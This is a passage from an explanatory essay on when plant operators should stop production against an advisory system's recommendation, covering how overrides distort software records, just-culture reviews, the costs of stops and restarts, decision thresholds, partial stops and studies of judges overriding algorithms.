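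The same gap makes the software look better than it is. Suppose it recommends continuing 1,000 times, and five of those recommendations would lead to a dangerous upset. Operators stop the plant in 24 cases, including four of the five dangerous ones. The plant keeps running in the other 976 and has one upset. Based on those 976 cases, the software was wrong about 0.1% of the time, but the true figure is 0.5%. The operators' stops kept four of its five mistakes off its record, while the 20 needless stops count against the operators.

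*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how far even a careful supervisor can misjudge a machine. The machine repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy, and the supervisor does not know whether it is better or worse at this than they are. For each patient, the supervisor weighs the machine's reading against their own and does what seems best. They find out whether the machine was right, and adjust their opinion of it, only if the patient has a biopsy.

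De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the supervisor can then fail to learn in two ways, even while updating their opinion correctly each time. If the machine is better but few patients need a biopsy, the supervisor's opinion can swing back and forth forever, so they keep overruling the machine. If the machine is worse and enough patients need a biopsy, the supervisor may become permanently convinced that it is better. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers teach, points out that frequent overruling therefore need not come from a dislike of machines.

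In a plant, continuing is the equivalent of the biopsy, because it is the choice that reveals the outcome. Continuing is nearly always safe, so a plant is probably closer to the case in which the supervisor wrongly comes to trust the machine. After hundreds of uneventful shifts, managers could conclude that the software judges danger better than their operators do, even though almost any software that recommended continuing would have had the same record. The model leaves out inspections, which sometimes show after a stop whether the danger was real, as they did at the nuclear station. It also assumes that the supervisor learns only from whether the machine was right, and not from the reasons for its recommendations.

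Managers might hope to decide whether to rely on the operator or the software by comparing their records. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines whether an observer can tell which of two parties is better informed when one makes the decisions, the other only gives advice, and the observer never sees the result of the option not taken. If one option is safe and the other is risky, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed party in the long run when the adviser goes first, but no such rule exists when the decision-maker does. In a control room the adviser goes first, because the operator sees the software's recommendation before deciding.

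Under the rule, a better-informed operator would beat the software by stopping and continuing at almost exactly the wrong times. The rule gives no points when the operator stops, since nobody sees what would have happened. To prove that a recommendation to continue was wrong, the operator would have to follow it and let the accident happen. When the recommendation was right, the operator would stop to deny the software credit.

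Babichenko assumes that both sides care only about winning, and calls this an extreme perspective. Real operators would not destroy a plant to make the software look bad. But if a manager ranked operators against software, the ranking would have the same basic fault, because a well-judged stop could never count in the operator's favor. In a related setting, where both sides choose simultaneously, Babichenko proves that no scoring rule can reliably identify the better-informed party and also guarantee more than half of the best attainable results. Choosing at random between the two options would guarantee half.

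### Reviewing the decision

A review should judge the decision on what the operator knew at the time, because the outcome is often unknown and usually misleading. Suppose that after the 2:11 hold, maintenance staff find that the drip was condensed steam stained by old oil in the insulation, so the hold was unnecessary. Before anyone tells the reviewers this, they should read the log as it stood at 2:11 and write down what they would have done. A reviewer from another site is useful because everyone at this one will have heard what maintenance found.

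The managers have a radio call reporting oil under an insulated pipe, and a reassuring estimate made without any data on the pipe wall. They then ask whether a competent operator could reasonably have put the chance of an accident above 0.5%. With hot oil apparently leaking, the answer is clearly yes, so the decision to stop was sound even though continuing would have been safe. An operator who ignored the call and kept running would have lost nothing, but managers can use the same method to conclude that the decision was bad and only turned out well by luck, and they should review it much more critically.

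CCPS ends its account by asking how investigators can discuss alternative actions without undermining the authority to stop. They could write each alternative as a change to the plant or the training. "Give field operators a way to tell oil from water at a safe distance" is more useful than "the operator should have checked for water", and it avoids blaming anyone. Their report should also state whether the operator could have known about each alternative in the time available at 2:11, since an engineer may have found it only after a week of analysis.

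The people who review a stop should not decide on discipline, bonuses or promotions, and should not share their notes with those who do. Operators will then have less reason to be guarded about what they saw and what they misunderstood. This separation is difficult at a small site, where one manager may do both jobs. A company also cannot promise that a court will never demand the notes. It should tell operators this in advance, because those who find out later will doubt its other assurances.

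Managers also need to review some cases where the operator accepted the advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on software that learns from doctors' responses to its recommendations, describes a clinician who accepts 95% of them without critical evaluation. These acceptances contain almost no information about whether the advice is good, but the software treats them as endorsements, so its early learning is biased towards what it already recommends. A plant manager can make the same mistake by taking a high acceptance rate as evidence that operators have good reason to trust the system.

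Reviewing only overrides is also unfair. The review itself becomes part of the deviation penalty, however kindly the reviewers behave, and an operator can avoid an hour of questions by accepting the system's recommendation to continue.

Reviewing a small random sample of cases would make reviews fairer but would find few in which an operator accepted a dangerous recommendation. If five in 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, a sample of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Managers should therefore add cases in which the software lacked information, such as those involving a report from the field, a bypassed trip or a failed sensor. For each case, they can ask what the operator checked and whether the operator would have continued without the advice.

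### Does immunity protect carelessness?

If nobody can get into trouble for stopping, a careless operator is protected as much as a careful one. An operator might doze off, wake to an alarm and shut down the unit in a panic when a small correction would have been enough. The colleagues who then spend the night restarting it may well want that operator held responsible.

The usual reply is that a company should have a "just culture", which protects honest mistakes but does not excuse negligence, recklessness or deliberate violations. Sidney Dekker acknowledges in *Just Culture* that some people suspect this lets employees escape accountability. Under such a policy, the company would protect an operator's decision to shut down but could still discipline them for sleeping on the job.

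That distinction is fair, but it creates a bad incentive. A shutdown leads to an investigation, which may reveal that the operator was asleep. If the operator lets the alarm run and nothing happens, probably nobody will know. The operators with the most to hide would therefore have the strongest reason not to stop. A company can weaken this incentive by counting a prompt stop in the operator's favour, but it cannot remove it completely without excusing the sleep.

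Someone also has to decide what counts as negligence. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book, Dekker imagines a prosecutor who promises to know negligence when they see it, and he doubts that anybody can. The decision is even harder for a manager who has just lost $2 million of production, since the same mistake tends to look more careless when it costs more.

Power also affects whether people find just culture procedures fair. In an interview published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the speaker describes research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, where doctors typically found the results of these procedures fair and nurses typically found them unfair. In a plant, the people who judge a stop are usually responsible for production, which puts the operator in the nurse's position. Heraghty, Rae and Dekker (2020), in *Managing accidents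 using retributive justice mechanisms*, examined how people experienced such procedures after five workplace accidents. The paper's subtitle refers to a just culture policy that "gets done to you", but five accidents are too few to show how often this happens.

Dekker argues that some forms of accountability serve safety better than others. A retributive review focuses on which rule somebody broke and what they deserve, while a restorative one is meant to repair the trust and relationships that the event damaged. After a needless stop, a restorative review could be a meeting where the operator explains the radio call to the people who had to restart the unit. Those people might leave less resentful and more willing to stop it themselves. A meeting would do little, however, about an operator who keeps falling asleep.

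A company can avoid most of the judgments about which stops deserve protection by promising never to punish an operator's decision to stop unless the operator acted dishonestly, for example by inventing a leak to get home early. Sleeping, drinking and falsifying records would remain ordinary disciplinary matters, with the awkward incentive already described. Havinga and colleagues cite the resilience researcher David Woods for the view that an organisation must support people who stop for safety reasons even when they turn out to be wrong. The Energy Institute likewise tells managers to accept that operators who err on the side of safety will make mistakes, including costly ones.

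Poor judgement would then be a matter for training, but managers should be slow to conclude that an operator has it. Suppose 30 operators have equally good judgement and each makes an average of one needless stop a year. By chance alone, two or three of them will make three or more in the same year. A manager who calls those operators in to discuss a pattern will mostly be responding to bad luck.

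### Signs that people are willing to stop

The Energy Institute offers two sets of indicators. Leading indicators warn early that people may not be willing to stop, and lagging indicators show that this reluctance has already had consequences.

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicators |
|---|---|
| Training and briefings do not cover willingness to act | Failures to shut down that lead to accidents or near misses |
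| Shutdown controls are badly placed or labelled | Leaks during which the plant kept running |
| Anecdotes suggest that people put production first | Penalties, however minor, for people who shut down the plant |
| Nobody has dealt with reported faults or damage | Failed attempts to shut down because of poor access or faulty controls |

Most of these are easy to check, but the plant in the CCPS case could have done well on several of them before the explosion. It gave operators clear written authority to stop, trained them accordingly, and had never disciplined anyone for stopping. The warning sign was the wording of its investigation reports. A company could read its last ten reports on shutdowns and count how many describe what the operator should have done to keep running. It could also ask operators directly, as Chevron did at Richmond, as long as somebody acts on the answers.

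Managers can use an advisory system's log to see how long operators take to put a unit on hold after a field report, and whether operators ever override a recommendation to continue when the software lacks relevant data. Managers should not base bonuses or targets on these figures.

A manager can learn very little from the number of stops alone, because a year without any may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to act. To find out which, the manager can take each leak reported that year and ask what the crew did in the first ten minutes.

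## What stopping costs, and how many needless stops to accept

Operators who feel free to stop production will sometimes do so unnecessarily, and the company pays for it. In the running example, a stop costs $2 million. Real costs vary with the unit, the season and the length of the outage, and people outside the company bear part of them.

### The bill for a stop

Lost output is usually the largest cost of stopping. In early 2026, the American fuel maker Calumet found organic chlorides in the feedstock tanks of its plant in Shreveport (Calumet, 2026). These contaminants corrode hot equipment and damage catalysts, so the company suspended much of the site to protect its employees and equipment. It lost about 750,000 barrels of production, or 15 days' worth at the 50,000 barrels a day the plant processed afterwards. At an illustrative round margin of $10 a barrel, that comes to $7.5 million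 before repairs and testing. The division's quarterly adjusted earnings fell to $44.3 million from $56.3 million a year earlier, but rising feedstock costs caused some of that drop.

A sudden stop can also spoil whatever is partway through the process. Operators may have to flare (burn off) gas that the unit can no longer hold. Equipment wears faster when it cools quickly and heats up again. The Energy Institute adds clean-up and possible regulatory action.

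McKinsey's *The case for doubling down on refinery reliability now* estimates that a mid-size refinery of average reliability can earn $20 million to $50 million a year less than one in the top quarter for reliability. At $2 million per stop, that gap equals the cost of 10 to 25 needless stops a year. Most of the gap presumably comes from breakdowns rather than cautious operators. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the estimate, because it advises refiners on closing the gap.

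Customers also pay for unplanned stoppages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a leak and fire at the Monroe Energy refinery near Philadelphia caused one of several that strained American fuel supplies that summer, when the Iran war was already disrupting the market. During a run of outages in 2023, refiners' margins on their products rose by $6 to $12 a barrel, according to McKinsey. A refinery that stops at such a time gives up more profit than usual. But an accident could keep it from selling at those prices for a year, so an accident costs more too. If both costs rise by half, the stopping threshold stays the same.

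The NRC's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) modelled how much wholesale electricity prices rise when one reactor is off. For the summer of 2025, it projected an increase of $4.22 to $6.20 per megawatt-hour in New England, depending on the reactor, but only about 20 cents in the Southeast. New England uses roughly 350,000 megawatt-hours on a summer day, so buyers would spend an extra $1.5 million to $2.2 million a day if they paid the higher price on all of it. Much of that money would go to other generators, so the region as a whole would lose less. The model may miss price spikes during extreme weather, when a stop would hurt customers most.

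While a reactor is shut down, its owner loses revenue. The owner may also have to buy replacement power to meet its contracts, as the American nuclear industry's trade association points out (NEI, 2024). In the 1980s, NRC's *Technical Specification Requirements for Plant Shutdown* put the cost of a shutdown at $300,000 a day. At that rate, a lost week like the one at the nuclear station in Hayes's study would cost $2.1 million in 1980s dollars, close to the figure in the running example.

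### The danger of starting up again

After nearly every stop, somebody has to restart the plant. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) explains why restarting is hazardous. Managers may be in a hurry, operators may be tired after long hours during the shutdown, and many plants need manual operation during start-up. A plant that runs continuously may start so rarely that its crew has little experience with start-up.

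A fire at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, shows how badly a start-up can go. In November 2023, the company was starting up an oil refinery unit for the first time since converting it. A pump caught fire on November 11, and the crew shut the unit down. They resumed the start-up about four days later without a formal check of every valve, according to CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025).

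A valve that should have been closed was open, so most of the diesel bypassed a fired heater instead of flowing through its tubes. The diesel left the line after the flow meter, so the meter still showed enough flow and the safety trip did not activate. Plates also blocked the air supply to two of the four lit burners, which led to fuel burning in the wrong part of the heater. Tubes with a design limit of 1,120°F reached 1,710°F. Just after midnight on November 19, one burst while a field operator was standing beside the heater to turn off burners by hand. The operator suffered third-degree burns over more than 80% of the body. The fire caused about $350 million in damage and put the unit out of service for about a year.

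No override caused this fire. The earlier shutdown was a response to a real fire, and starting a unit in a new role is harder than restarting one after a short pause. Another stop might even have prevented the injury. Nine of the 13 temperature readings inside the heater were in alarm, and the control room could have shut the heater down remotely, but Marathon's alarms required operators only to troubleshoot.

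A shutdown can also create a new hazard. In November 2014, solid material plugged a pipe after a shutdown at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas. Days later, 24,000 pounds of toxic methyl mercaptan escaped while workers were trying to deal with the blockage and restart the process. Four employees died, according to EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021).

Published figures on how often start-ups go wrong disagree. The CSB says in a safety digest that accidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, citing a 1992 list of large property losses. The digest also cites a 2010 study in which half of refining incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. AIChE, however, counted only three start-ups of continuous equipment among 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, although those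 three killed 22 people.

An operator would need to know the chance of an accident per restart, which none of these figures measures. The table shows an estimate of it for a hypothetical unit that has one two-day startup a year and one major accident per 1,000 years of normal running.

| Interpretation | Chance of an accident per restart |
|---|---|
| A day of start-up is five times as dangerous as a normal day | 0.003% |
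| 3 in 38 accidents happen during start-up | 0.009% |
| Half of accidents happen during start-up | 0.1% |
| Start-ups have five times as many accidents as normal running | 0.5% |

"Five times more often" could mean either the top row or the bottom row, and the two differ by a factor of about 180. Restarting after a suspected leak is probably more dangerous than an average start-up, because the crew has a repair to make and less time to plan.

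### What restarting does to the threshold

Let q be the chance that the restart leads to an accident as costly as the one the operator feared. Every stop then carries an extra expected loss of q × c2, whether or not it was needed. Stopping is the better choice when

p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1 + q × c2

which rearranges to

p > (c1 + q × c2) / (c1 + c2)

In the running example, where a needless stop costs $2 million and an accident $400 million, the restart matters little if q is 0.1% but a great deal if it is 1%:

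| Restart risk (q) | Stopping threshold | Needless stops per prevented accident, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 167 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 66 |

The operator who has heard about the dripping oil and puts the risk at 2% should stop in all three cases, and should continue only if q is above about 1.5%. The formula also overstates the restart risk when the unit is due for an overhaul next week, because the crew would soon have to shut down and restart it anyway.

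For some plants, stopping can be more dangerous than the fault. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Operating rules typically require a shutdown when safety equipment fails, even if a stopped reactor needs that equipment. *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, 1993) calculated the risk of core damage for such failures at Grand Gulf, an American nuclear power station.

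Shutting down carried about twice the risk of continuing to run during an average repair when two of the plant's three service water systems were out of action, and about three times the risk when all three were. But if only one had failed and the repair would take more than about three days, shutting down was safer. Mankamo and colleagues warn against trying a repair first and then shutting down when time runs out, because the plant is then exposed to both risks. They say that if the plant clearly has to stop, the decision should be made as early as possible.

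These results come from a model of one reactor, but chemical reactions that keep producing heat pose a similar problem. The crew needs to know beforehand whether stopping after a cooling failure would make things better or worse.

### Two hundred needless stops

Leaving the restart aside, 200 needless stops at $2 million each cost as much as one $400 million accident. A company should therefore accept up to 200 needless stops for every accident prevented. A manager who has just paid for three needless stops in a row may find that number unreasonable.

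That ratio applies to the weakest warnings worth acting on, so the average should be lower. Operators who stop at a 2% risk make about 49 needless stops for each accident they prevent. Those stops cost $98 million, and preventing the accident saves $400 million. If a company's average reached 200, its operators would probably be making many stops at risks below the threshold.

The ratio also depends heavily on the size of the accident. chemXplore's trade report *MOL* puts the cost of restoring a crude oil unit at Hungary's Danube refinery after a fire in October 2025 at about $56 million. If that were the only cost, 28 needless stops would cost as much as the accident, and the threshold would be 3.4%. With the $350 million of damage at Martinez, the ratio would be 175. Both figures leave out almost a year of lost production, and the Martinez figure covers only property damage, not the harm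 to the operator. A more expensive stop lowers the ratio. If each stop cost $7.5 million, roughly the cost of the lost output at Shreveport, a $400 million accident would justify only 53 needless stops.

### Stopping part of the way

Operators can often remove much of the danger for much less than the cost of a full stop. Suppose the risk is 0.3%, and cutting the feed rate would cost $0.2 million and remove 80% of it:

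| Choice | Cost of the action | Remaining risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | 0.3% | $1.2 million |
| Cut the rate | $0.2 million | 0.06% | $0.44 million |
| Full stop | $2.0 million | 0% | $2.0 million |

An operator who could only continue or stop should continue here, leaving the company with an expected loss of $1.2 million. Cutting the rate reduces that loss by almost two-thirds. With these costs, it's the best of the three choices for any risk between about 0.06% and 2.2%. It also avoids a restart, an advantage the table leaves out.

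The weak point is the assumption that the rate cut removes 80% of the risk. If it does, the expected loss at a 2% risk is $1.8 million, slightly less than the $1.96 million for a full stop. If it removes only 10%, the expected loss is $7.4 million. The rate cut has to remove at least 78% of the risk to beat a full stop, and the reduced feed at Richmond can't have removed nearly that much.

A partial stop can also give somebody time to look. Suppose the operator's 2% is the risk over an eight-hour shift, and comes from a 20% chance that the drip is oil and a 10% chance of an accident if it is. The operator cuts the rate for an hour while a colleague checks from a safe distance, and orders a full stop only if the drip turns out to be oil. The expected loss is then:

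$0.2 million (rate cut) + $0.2 million (risk during the hour) + 20% × $2 million (full stop) = $0.8 million

This is less than half the loss from an immediate full stop. It assumes that the rate cut still removes 80% of the risk, that the danger is spread evenly over the shift, and that the colleague can tell oil from water.

Nuclear plants also face the question of how far to shut down. *Change in Technical Specifications End States*, a proposal from an American industry group called the Technical Specification Task Force, would let certain reactors stay in hot shutdown during many repairs instead of cooling down completely. It lists shorter outages as the benefit. But Mankamo and colleagues found that Grand Gulf, a different type of reactor, should usually go quickly to cold shutdown, where another way of removing heat was available.

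### When nobody knows the probability

An operator can't measure the difference between a 0.3% risk and a 0.6% risk, and specialists with weeks to calculate may not do much better. NRC work in the 1980s compared shutting down a reactor that had lost two backup systems for supplying cooling water with keeping it running. The estimated rate for shutting down was 3.5 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. For keeping it running, the rate was 2.2 if the repair took one day, 3.2 if it took a day and a half, and 4.3 if it took two days. Half a day's difference in repair time was therefore enough to change which option had the lower estimated risk.

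The shutdown figure also depended on a guess about how often shutting down would interrupt the reactor's water supply. The NRC then divided both results by 30, because an industry body thought the data greatly exaggerated the danger. This does not change which option is safer, but it shows how uncertain the level of risk was.

An operator who is unsure of the risk should use the average of the possible risks, because expected loss depends on that average. Suppose their best guess is 0.2%, below the threshold, but 0.02% and 2% seem equally plausible. The average of the three is 0.74%, which is above the threshold, so they should stop. The 2% needs some support, such as a report of oil, because a person could justify almost any stop by imagining a large enough risk. The restart risk is uncertain too, and averaging its possible values can raise the threshold.

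Mistakes close to the threshold cost little. An operator who stops at a 0.4% risk, when continuing would have been slightly better, costs the company about $0.4 million on average, while one who continues at a 2% risk costs it $6 million. Recognising risks well above the threshold is therefore more useful for operators than estimating small ones precisely.

### Do people override well?

All this assumes that operators are reasonably good at telling danger from safety. Studies of other jobs suggest that people who override software often make matters worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override either recommendation.

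The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

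Other professions have had similar trouble. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites research finding that hiring managers overruled an algorithm because of personal biases and that radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions.

Part of this objection fails because errors have unequal costs. In the running example, operators can be wrong nearly every time they stop and still save the company money. The bail study also did not test whether judges were cautious enough. It compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who overrode the algorithm only to detain more people would have scored the same as the algorithm. If a plant's software has too high a threshold for stopping because it ignores deaths and injuries, an operator can improve on it by being more cautious.

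But operators still have to do better than chance. Suppose the software recommends continuing 100,000 times, and 100 of those cases are dangerous. If operators stop the plant 1,000 times at random, they will prevent about one accident, saving $400 million at a cost of $2 billion. To break even with 1,000 stops, they have to catch five of the 100 dangerous cases. If each restart carries a 1% risk of an accident, the average cost of a stop rises to about $6 million, and they have to catch about 15.

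Operators who do better than chance might still do worse than software whose threshold for stopping was lowered until it recommended the same number of stops. The bail judges did worse in a comparison of this kind. So where instruments record the danger, a company may gain more by making the software more cautious than by encouraging overrides. A lower threshold would not help with the oil leak, because the software has no data that distinguishes that pipe from the others.

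The judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. Almog also describes a more successful case, from Grimon and Mills's study of child protection workers. These workers knew that the algorithm used only a family's background and that they alone had the details of the latest call. They had also received training on what they could judge better than the algorithm. The operator with the radio call is in much the same position if they know the software has no data on the pipe.

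The weaker judges tended to overreact to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results. Operators who have just watched footage of a refinery fire may likewise stop production more often when the risk is low, so a run of stops in the following weeks would be poor evidence that the plant had become more dangerous.

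### Making stops cheaper

The cheaper and safer a stop is, the less it matters if the operator was wrong. Storage tanks between units can lower the cost by letting the rest of the plant run while one unit is down. If this cut the cost of a needless stop from $2 million to $0.5 million, the threshold would fall to about 0.12%, and the company could accept 800 needless stops per prevented accident.

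The tank has to be partly full so that the units after it have something to draw on and the units before it have room for their product. It also adds to the flammable liquid on the site.

A quicker restart saves money only if it is just as careful. If the crew saves $0.5 million by hurrying but raises the restart risk by 0.125 percentage points, the added risk cancels the saving. The plant should save time by preparing in advance. The CSB's digest recommends written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown, checklists and diagrams for valve positions, limits on working hours, and practice on simulators. After the Martinez fire, the CSB also told the plant to have operators walk the unit and check the valves before every start-up, including after unplanned shutdowns.

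Finally, a company can change which budget covers the loss from a stop. If a stop counts against the shift's production figures, the crew's results suffer for a decision that protects the whole site. The company could instead lower the shift's target by the lost output and charge the loss to a site-wide reserve, such as $8 million a year for four needless stops. The site manager would be responsible for the total and can address its causes, such as faulty sensors and leaking valves.

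The reserve must not become a limit on stops, because an operator who sees oil dripping from a pipe has as much reason to stop production after four needless stops as after none. Managers also shouldn't pay out the unspent reserve as a year-end bonus, since each stop would then cost the crew money again.
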